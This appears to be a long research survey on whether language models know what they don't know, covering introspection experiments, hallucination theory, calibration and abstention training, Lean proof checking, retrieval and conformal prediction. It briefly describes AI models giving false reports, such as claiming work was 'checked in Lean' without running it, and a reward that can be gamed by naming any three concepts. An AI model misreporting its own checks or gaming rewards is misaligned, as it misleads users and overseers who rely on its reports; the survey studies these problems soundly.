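Lindsey (2026) ran a more direct test at Anthropic, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The study recorded the activation pattern associated with a word such as "dust", added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection and identified the concept before it had printed the word, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

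This is good evidence that a report can depend on an internal state, because Lindsey changed the state and the report changed with it. But the ability was fragile. When the prompt did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the model's answers suggested that it had noticed the change in only 2 of 50 trials. The tests ended before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may understate what current models can do.

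Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to vouching for an answer. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also added the activations for "bread" to the earlier part of the conversation, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude seems to have compared the word with its own earlier activations, and changing those activations was enough to make it endorse a word it had not chosen.

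None of these three studies tested whether a model can tell which factual questions it will get right. A model can do this more easily by judging how hard a question is for anyone than by introspecting. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. Both know the same 40, neither knows another 40, and each knows a different 10 of the remaining 20. A forecaster who knows only which questions are generally easy or hard can predict the first model's result on the 80 shared questions and can expect to guess 10 of the other 20 correctly, which gives 90% accuracy without any self-knowledge.

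Only the 20 questions on which the models differ can distinguish a model's access to its own knowledge from its ability to judge difficulty. Researchers can train both models on the first model's record of right and wrong answers, then ask both to predict the first model's results on new questions. If the first model has access to its own knowledge, it should predict better than the second on the questions where they differ. Song and colleagues' objection applies here too, so the second model should be as similar to the first as possible.

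Kadavath and colleagues ran a test of this kind by comparing two similar models. Binder and colleagues call the result "mixed but generally positive" and think newer models need a more systematic test. In their own experiments, models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared on a question that matters to users: whether a model will change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

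The consistency signal that Yax and colleagues found is a plausible case of limited self-access, because the models could use it on subjects far from their training. But different models may be inconsistent on the same questions. If so, a second model trained on the first one's record would judge the first one's knowledge just as well.

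## Why do models answer when they do not know, and how far can training change it?

A model can have internal signs that it lacks an answer and still give one. The best-known explanation comes from Adam Kalai and three co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, who published it as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining leads models to make false statements even when all the training text is true, and that developers then reward models for guessing.

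### How true text can produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. In their judging test, half of the texts come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that

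error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is how often the model writes an error, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's own output that it would accept and the share of the training text that it would accept.

The model can fail the judging test in two ways, and each implies errors in its writing:

- It accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
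- It rejects valid text. Suppose it rejects a share b of the training text, which adds b/2 to its misjudgement rate. If δ is zero, rejected texts also make up a share b of what it writes. At most |V|/|E| of that can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a question about it has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that has learned only that people answer such questions with a date gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the test. The bound on its error rate is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0, or 99.5%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

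Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts it accepts, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training optimizes for such improvements.

A model can misjudge because it lacks facts or because it is badly suited to a task, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

### Birthdays that appear only once

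A second bound estimates how many such errors to expect. It assumes that the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, and that questions come up as often in use as in the training text. With N training examples, of which a share s state a fact that appears nowhere else, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms are 0.5% and 1.5%, so the bound is about 18% if δ is zero. With only 10,000 examples, the second correction alone is 90%, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

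The share of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is roughly 20%. A model has no way to work out a birthday it has never read, though it may well remember one it has read once. A model with δ = 0 can achieve an error rate only slightly above the bound by memorising every birthday it reads and, for the rest, giving random dates as often as the training text gives an answer.

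Despite these results, a finished assistant need not hallucinate. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions, and a model has memorised enough birthdays to answer 80% of them. If it replies "I don't know" to the rest, it makes no errors. It would accept all of its own output but only 80% of the training text, so δ is 20%, which cancels the 20% in the bound. A model that never errs must therefore depart from its training text, in which people who answer a question usually know the answer.

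Calibration in this theory means matching the training text in one respect. This is different from confidence agreeing with accuracy, which the abstaining model could also achieve. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues say that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

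### Scores that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests of language models give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

OpenAI's summary compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns show scores with a penalty of L points for each error.

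| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, though it makes almost three times as many errors as the newer model. Deducting even one twentieth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

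Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential tests, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench could rate a reply that admitted uncertainty below one with factual errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding a few hallucination tests will achieve little while the main tests reward guessing.

This may overstate the power of leaderboards. They influence a model only through developers' choices about data, rewards and which version to release, and developers can choose caution anyway. Some did, judging by the low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in 2026. Right-or-wrong scoring affects a model more directly when developers use it as the training reward, which is common for models that reason before answering.

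Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an "open rubric". For the *Nature* article, they tested four frontier models this way on SimpleQA. The models changed how often they abstained depending on the penalty, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, the score for always abstaining.

A negative score at L = 3 means that the model got fewer than 75% of its attempted answers right, although it should have attempted only questions it had more than a 75% chance of getting right. For instance, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 42 right scores 42 − 3 × 18 = −12. The models adjusted in the right direction but overestimated their chances. SimpleQA may exaggerate the problem, since its makers chose questions that earlier models got wrong.

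An open rubric also leaves a gap in ordinary use, because a parent asking about a dose will not mention a value of L.

### Teaching refusals

In the most direct training method, the developer asks the model questions with known answers, then trains it to reply "I don't know" to the ones it gets wrong. Meta used a version of this for Llama 3 in 2024, with questions generated from the model's own training documents.

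One difficulty is deciding which questions the model has missed. If it gets a question right on 60% of runs, a developer who tests it once will mark the question for refusal 40% of the time. Repeated attempts give a better estimate, but the developer must then decide how often the model has to be right before it should answer, which amounts to choosing one value of L for all future users.

Another difficulty is that some errors resemble knowledge inside the model. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, refusal training mostly did not prevent errors that drew on a real association, which are more common on well-known subjects. If the refusal rates they found held at every level of popularity, the model would decline about 68% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong about the best-known subjects, and over 81% of those about the most obscure.

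In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to say whether they know an answer. The model answers a question and, in a separate conversation, says yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matches whether it answered correctly. If its chance of being right is p, "yes" earns the second point with probability p and "no" with probability 1 − p. The model should therefore say yes when p is above 50%, the same threshold as at L = 1.

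Before training, Qwen2.5 7B was wrong on 33% of the questions it claimed to know and right on 41% of those it claimed not to know. Training lowered these figures to 27% and 36%. Its accuracy also rose, from 50% to 61%, which would reduce errors on the questions it claimed to know even without any gain in self-knowledge. Park and colleagues therefore also used d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, separately from its general tendency to claim knowledge. d′ rose from 0.64 to 0.94, where 0 is chance and about 1 is moderate ability.

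Their results for Gemini 3 Flash, which they did not train, show why such a measure is needed. Its yes or no correctly indicated whether it got the question right 90.7% of the time, the best of any model they tested. But it got 92.7% right, so it would have done better by saying yes every time.

They also tested whether the models were just reacting to familiar names. They first taught a model invented facts, then trained its self-reports on real trivia. Its self-reports about the invented facts also improved, even though the self-report training had not included them.

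### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also ask for a probability and leave the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and rewarded it with

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

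Suppose that chance is 60%.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

If the model has probability p of being right and reports probability q, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given p, this is highest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and accurately reporting the probability that it is right.

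With the Brier term alone, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. Adding the point for correctness removes this incentive to be wrong on purpose, but it would not do so with some other proper scoring rules. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, still less than the deliberately wrong answer.

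Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but sometimes left out one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
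|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have output nearly 100% confidence for every answer. Its calibration error on HotpotQA, 0.37, is exactly the gap between 100% and its accuracy of 63%, and the same is true on the other datasets. The calibration reward corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy.

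On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence ranked its answers about as well as before, but the percentages were off by 21 points on average. This would happen if the model had learned a general sign that an answer may be wrong, such as the inconsistency that Yax and colleagues found, and how often that sign accompanies errors on HotpotQA. The sign would still help rank answers to other questions, but the percentages would be wrong. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, for a total above 100%.

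The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward. Asking the model trained only for correctness to think about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

This reward does not train the model to abstain, because even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.0001, which is more than the model could get by declining. So someone else has to decide which answers are too doubtful to use.

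### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer. The first large comparison, the 2025 benchmark AbstentionBench, suggested that this training makes models worse at abstaining. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), the benchmark found that the training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in fields it had covered. The figure comes from only two pairs of models.

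In September 2026, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. Some questions came from AbstentionBench, and others were school mathematics problems with one necessary quantity missing, such as a shopping bill without one of the prices. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions.

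At least on this kind of question, the reasoning models often wrote that information was missing, typically within the first quarter of their working, but carried on without acting on it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that all the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people. The people had an advantage because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to write their own replies, although their prompt included a warning that information might be missing.

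The harm is at least partly reversible. The same researchers trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalised them for continuing to reason after they had established whether anything was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The test questions were new but came from the same two collections as the training questions.

Such training need not make a model worse at hard problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested two models on 450 difficult mathematics problems before and after training them on questions with missing premises. Given eight attempts at each problem, one model solved 389 before training and 391 after, and the other solved 345 before and 350 after. These gains are too small to count as improvement.

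Şenol and colleagues' results suggest that noticing when a question leaves out needed information, such as a price, is a different skill from noticing a gap in the model's own memory, such as a birthday. Reasoning can help on factual questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinated less than earlier models, especially when it reasoned. But The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate of 38.2% on a difficult test called HalluHard, even with web search.

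The evidence is therefore stronger against rewarding only final answers than against reasoning itself. A model trained that way gets no reward for stopping when it finds a gap, but may get one for guessing.

### Certificates of ignorance

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, trained a model to produce something close to a self-certification. When a question lies beyond its knowledge, the model fills in a form instead of answering. On the form, it identifies the gap between two fields, lists the concepts needed to fill it, suggests a search query and rates its confidence that it does not know the answer.

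The trained model, based on Qwen3-14B, produced a correctly formatted certificate for 731 of 735 test questions (99.46%). The study did not test whether the certificates were true, meaning whether the model really lacked the knowledge it disclaimed.

The reward did not depend on a certificate's stated confidence of ignorance. A certificate earned 0.2 for valid formatting, up to 0.3 for listing at least three concepts, and up to 0.5 for overlap between the words of its search query and a reference list of concepts. It could therefore earn half the maximum reward by naming any three concepts in the right format. The average overlap on the test questions was 0.178, which would add only 0.5 × 0.178 = 0.089 to the reward.

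The test questions make the result harder to interpret. Qwen3-14B wrote them by combining questions from two fields, such as biology and economics, and the study kept those that the model rated as sufficiently likely to be too hard for anyone who knew only one field. A question that needs two fields may still be easy for a model that was trained on both. The test also included no ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", so a model that issued a certificate in reply to every question would have done just as well.

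Sahoo suggests using the certificates to plan searches, which is more promising because a query can be useful even if the model is wrong about what it doesn't know. The evidence so far is slight. On 100 questions, a measure of word overlap with the reference concepts rose from 0.0421 to 0.0436, and only 27 of the replies improved. A better test would mix questions the model can and cannot answer, supply the concepts named in each certificate, and check whether the model can then answer.

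### When the model's knowledge changes

A model that has learned to judge its knowledge well may lose this ability when a developer updates it. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (September 2026), using versions of three open models saved at different stages of pretraining. They trained add-on weights to produce confidence scores for early versions, then tested those weights on later versions.

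An ordinary test would have been misleading. When the researchers reused an early version's confidence scores for a later version's answers, the AUC was above 0.8. The scores contained no information about the later version, but they still worked because both versions got mostly the same questions right. The researchers therefore also tested each method on questions that one version got right and another got wrong. On these, the reused scores had an AUC of exactly 0.5.

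One method they tested needs no training and uses the consistency of the model's answers. For Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!* questions, its AUC was 0.886 across all questions, almost equal to the 0.890 of a method trained on the later versions themselves. The gap was wider on questions where knowledge had changed, at 0.760 against 0.825.

Training on early versions gave less reliable results. For the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, the resulting confidence had an AUC of 0.860 on all trivia questions but only 0.688 on those where knowledge had changed. A rule that ignored the questions and trusted later versions more scored 0.712.

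A confidence method can do well by learning which questions are easy, but this does not help when a new version of a model knows the answer to a question the old one didn't. Wang and colleagues trained a method on two versions of a model, using real marks for one version's answers and random marks for the other's. The method generally failed on the version with random marks and worked as well as before on the other. Two methods can therefore perform equally well on one version of a model and very differently on the next.

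Training on several versions with real marks usually helped, and for Marin 8B it raised the AUC on changed trivia questions from 0.642 to 0.806. But even methods trained on the later versions lost most of their advantage on biomedical questions, a subject absent from their training. The study used unfinished text predictors, whose knowledge may change more between versions than an assistant's in a routine update. A smaller update would affect fewer questions, but these would include questions about the facts it was meant to correct, such as the name of a new prime minister.

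<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: I did not use S8 or S12 (the Nature article's full text and supplement), because the tool's refusal told the researcher not to seek the article elsewhere. The theory follows the 2025 preprint, partly from memory because S6 holds only its abstract; the open-rubric results come from your brief and section 1, so per-model scores are missing. The Llama 3 example and the remark on how SimpleQA was built are also from memory. S1 and S4 contain no text on how Gemini 4 learned to abstain, so the section does not cover it. -->

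## What can outside checks certify that a model cannot?

Researchers can measure how well a model's confidence still matches its accuracy after an update because they already have the answers to their test questions. People who ask a language model something usually don't have the answer, but they may be able to check the model's response using a document, a proof checker or the model's record on similar questions. These checks often settle a narrower question than whether the response is true.

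### Support and truth

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) distinguishes the truth of an answer from its support. An answer has support if the supplied evidence entails it. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and supplies documents about the country's population and largest cities, none of which mentions its government. If the model answers "Canberra" from memory, the answer is true but has no support.

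Suppose a document wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. If a model repeats this figure for the summit of Everest, where water boils at about 70°C, the document supports the answer, but the answer is false.

Let K be the set of claims in an answer, and E* everything that follows from the evidence by agreed rules of inference. The answer has support if

K ⊆ E*.

This condition does not mention the facts about Australia or Everest, so the answer and the evidence are enough to determine whether it holds. Karpowicz proves that a program can carry out the check if the answer makes a finite number of claims and some procedure can always decide whether a given claim belongs to E*. The program then only has to go through the claims one by one. (Karpowicz calls answers with support "grounded", but this is not the grounding that connects words to things.)

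The hard part is deciding whether a claim belongs to E*. If the evidence is a table of capitals, the procedure can look the claim up. With ordinary prose, it has to work out what the answer claims and whether a passage implies it. Developers often give this job to another language model, which can also make mistakes. Karpowicz shows that a checker able to judge every possible answer must in effect contain everything the evidence entails.

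The theory also assumes that adding evidence never cancels an earlier conclusion, which is often false in legal reasoning. In Taranukhin and Shwartz's appeal-deadline example, the answer "30 days" passes the check if the evidence omits the exception for cases involving a federal agency. Karpowicz acknowledges that this kind of reasoning needs a more complex theory.

The facts can differ while all of a model's internal signals stay the same, as in Mason and Anand's two possible worlds, so none of those signals can certify truth in the worst case. Karpowicz accepts that they can still predict errors on average.

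The "impossibility" in the paper's title comes from other theorems, which treat the parts of a model as bidders competing to influence its answer. When the parts compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once, including truthful reporting and adding no confidence beyond what the parts supplied. One version measures the gap between the confidence of the whole and that of its parts. This gap is positive even in a worked example where a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", and its size depends on how the model is divided into parts. The gap therefore cannot show whether an answer is false, as Karpowicz says.

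### Proofs and programs

No procedure can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms. Checking a finished proof is much easier, because it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program such as Lean can do this for a proof written by a model, and the result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or how reliable the model is.

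On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release included Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two.

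Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if Lean code had covered it.

A checked proof establishes the formal statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the manuscript. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. OpenAI presents one manuscript as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean code covers only a corollary. Mason and Anand's Lean proof likewise stopped before the last step of their argument.

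A formal statement can also be subtly wrong. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Fermat's Last Theorem requires n to be greater than 2, so if someone accidentally added the condition that n is less than 3, no n would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof that didn't establish any case of the theorem.

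Anyone who knows Lean could spot the error with 0, but errors are harder to spot in statements that rest on thousands of lines of definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The post describes the proof itself as the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

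Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. They also counted 14 manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. In November, Xena found that in many cases nobody had yet done the checks systematically, though the writer had no reason to expect them to fail. The proof checker Lean can have faults too, and in 2026 its developers reported a bug of the kind that can let an invalid proof through.

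Tests of a computer program usually establish less than a proof does. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. If the model also wrote the tests, it may have left those years out because it did not know they were exceptions.

Random tests can support a claim about how often a program fails. A program that fails on at least 1% of inputs has at most a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of passing 300 random tests. Passing all 300 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. If the tester draws years from 1901 to 2099, a faulty leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4 will pass every test, because every year divisible by 4 in that range is a leap year.

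### Retrieval and models without memories

Retrieval, or searching for documents, makes it possible to check whether a claim has support, but the documents may themselves be wrong. If three web pages copied the same mistaken article, finding all three adds almost no evidence beyond finding one.

Karpowicz considers a system that retrieves passages from trusted documents, shows them to the user unaltered, and then has a model summarise them. The user can compare the summary with the passages. But the search may have missed something relevant, the summary may add a connection that the passages don't make, and the user may not understand the subject well enough to notice. Karpowicz concludes that the design moves the problem to the user's judgement.

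A model may also mix the retrieved passages with what it remembers. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent this by replacing the names of people, places and organisations in the pretraining text with labels such as PERSON184. A name kept the same label throughout a document but got a new one in the next, so the model could learn how to read about people without learning facts about anyone in particular. When the model is used, a program replaces the names in the question and documents with labels, then restores them in the answer.

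The table compares ordinary and knowledgeless versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each trained on 10 billion tokens. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and Natural Questions contains real questions from Google users.

| Measure | Ordinary | Knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD accuracy, no passage supplied | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| SQuAD accuracy, passage supplied | 47.7% | 53.8% |
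| Natural Questions score, with a search tool | 38.2 | 44.9 |
| How often the model searched | 41% | 56% |
| Answers without support | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| Calibration error, with text supplied | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| AUC of confidence, with text supplied | 0.756 | 0.795 |

The result in the first row follows partly from the design. The knowledgeless model receives a question about the capital of Australia as one about the capital of some numbered place, which nobody could answer without a document. The other rows are more informative because they show that the model used supplied text better and gave fewer answers that the text did not support.

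A model like this should decline the question about Australia if the documents don't mention the capital, whereas an ordinary model would probably say "Canberra" and be right. But it cannot mistake a familiar name for knowledge of the person, a mistake that caused some hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It can still learn falsehoods that involve no names, such as "Water boils at 100°C at every altitude", because the substitution would leave them unchanged.

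Cohen and colleagues also compared cases where the search found the right passage with cases where it didn't. Without that passage, the ordinary model's score fell from 86.1 to 54.3 and the knowledgeless model's from 89.4 to 62.7. The knowledgeless model's score fell less, but both models depended heavily on what the search returned. The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters and needed extra training for each kind of test, so the results may not carry over to the much larger assistants people use.

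### A cutoff from graded questions

When an answer can't be checked against a document or proof, a user may have to settle for a limit on how often the system is wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets such a limit by using a model's confidence to produce a shortlist of possible answers. It guarantees that the shortlist will contain the right answer at least a chosen percentage of the time.

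*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction in a system called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl on the counter and a metal one, which could start a fire. A language model proposes several next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to make a shortlist. If the shortlist has only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

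In this small example, the robot's owner accepts an error rate of ε = 20%:

1. Collect some past situations and have a person mark the right step in each. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the right step 95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 35% and 10%.
2. Subtract each probability from 1 to get an error score. The scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.
3. With N situations, find the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65.
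4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 35%.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 40%, both make the shortlist and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 80% and 15%, the robot uses the plastic bowl.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new situation comes from the same source as the other nine, its error score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The shortlist leaves out the right step only if that score is one of the two highest, which has a probability of 2 in 10. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Worse probabilities generally lead to longer shortlists, so the robot must ask for help more often.

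The 20% is an average over possible sets of nine situations as well as over new situations, so a particular set can give a worse result. For about one set in a hundred, the shortlists would contain the right step at most 46% of the time. With the 400 situations Ren and colleagues used, that figure is about 75%. They also made the cutoff stricter, so that the robot would reach its target with 99% probability. The guarantee also assumes that the person always picks the right step when it is on the shortlist. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

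The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the graded ones. A cutoff based on June 2024 questions about prime ministers gives no guarantee for July, after the British election. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the movements of a robot searching for an object in buildings it has not seen. These buildings can still be similar to those used to set the cutoff, but a cutoff from family homes may not work in a warehouse.

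The guarantee also covers all tasks together, including those on which the robot asks for help. Suppose a robot asks for help on 50 of 100 tasks and does the rest alone. An error rate of 20% permits 20 failures, and if all of them were among the tasks it did alone, it would be wrong on 40% of those. This can happen if the model gives a high probability to one wrong step, as in a self-consistent error. Conformal prediction limits how common such errors are but does not identify them.

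*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) addresses the related problem of when a language model should rewrite a robot's instructions, since rewriting sometimes makes the robot do worse. The method sets its cutoff using only examples in which rewriting did harm. With 19 such examples and a permitted rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 18th lowest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. The system should then rewrite in at most 10% of the cases where rewriting would do harm, however rare those cases are.

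A developer could treat a language model's wrong answers the same way, choosing a confidence cutoff that at most 10% of them exceed. But if more than 10% of the model's errors come with 99% confidence, the cutoff would have to be at least 99%, and many right answers would not exceed it either. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) is one of several studies that apply conformal methods to abstention. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies them to a model that judges a robot's possible actions, so that the robot can learn from the situation as well as act or ask.

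### Whose certificate is it?

Lean can certify a model's proof, but the model's report that Lean accepted it can be false, since a model can write "checked in Lean" without having run Lean. A reader who wants Lean's assurance therefore needs the code and a way to run it. Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the writer's computer ran out of memory. The writer would not make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine large enough to compile it.

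A Lean proof would be worth just as much if a much less reliable model had written it, because its validity doesn't depend on its author. The same is true of a quotation that a reader can find in the cited document. A conformal cutoff, however, is set for a particular model. If the developer replaces or updates that model, the old graded situations don't give definite information about the new probabilities, so someone has to set the cutoff again.

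Conformal prediction comes closest to a model certifying itself, because it uses the model's own confidence to rank the options and choose a shortlist. But the guarantee comes from the people who marked the right answers and checked that new situations would resemble the old ones.

Tools also leave some judgements to the model. It may have to translate a question into a formal statement, choose a source or decide whether to check at all. In the search test by Cohen and colleagues, the ordinary model answered 59% of the Natural Questions without searching, and the knowledgeless model answered 44%. A model that is confidently wrong about a birthday may not look it up. A developer can make the model search every time, but this takes extra time and money on questions it would have answered correctly from memory.

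## What should a model say about its limits, and how do people respond?

When a model gives a birthday from memory and nobody looks it up, readers can judge the answer only by its wording. Developers have published instructions on how that wording should show doubt, and psychologists have begun to measure how readers respond.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The greater the doubt and the more harm an error could do, the more explicit the model should be. OpenAI also ranked five outcomes, from best to worst:

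1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

How sure a model must be before it answers depends on the values given to the outcomes, not just their ranking. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points, and the model's chance of being right is p. On average, a hedged answer is worth 0.8p − (1 − p), a confident answer is worth p − 3(1 − p), and declining is worth 0. The model should then decline if p is below 56%, hedge if it is between 56% and 91%, and answer plainly if it is higher.

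The scheme also assumes that readers notice the hedge. A hedged wrong answer does as much harm as a confident one if readers rely on both equally.

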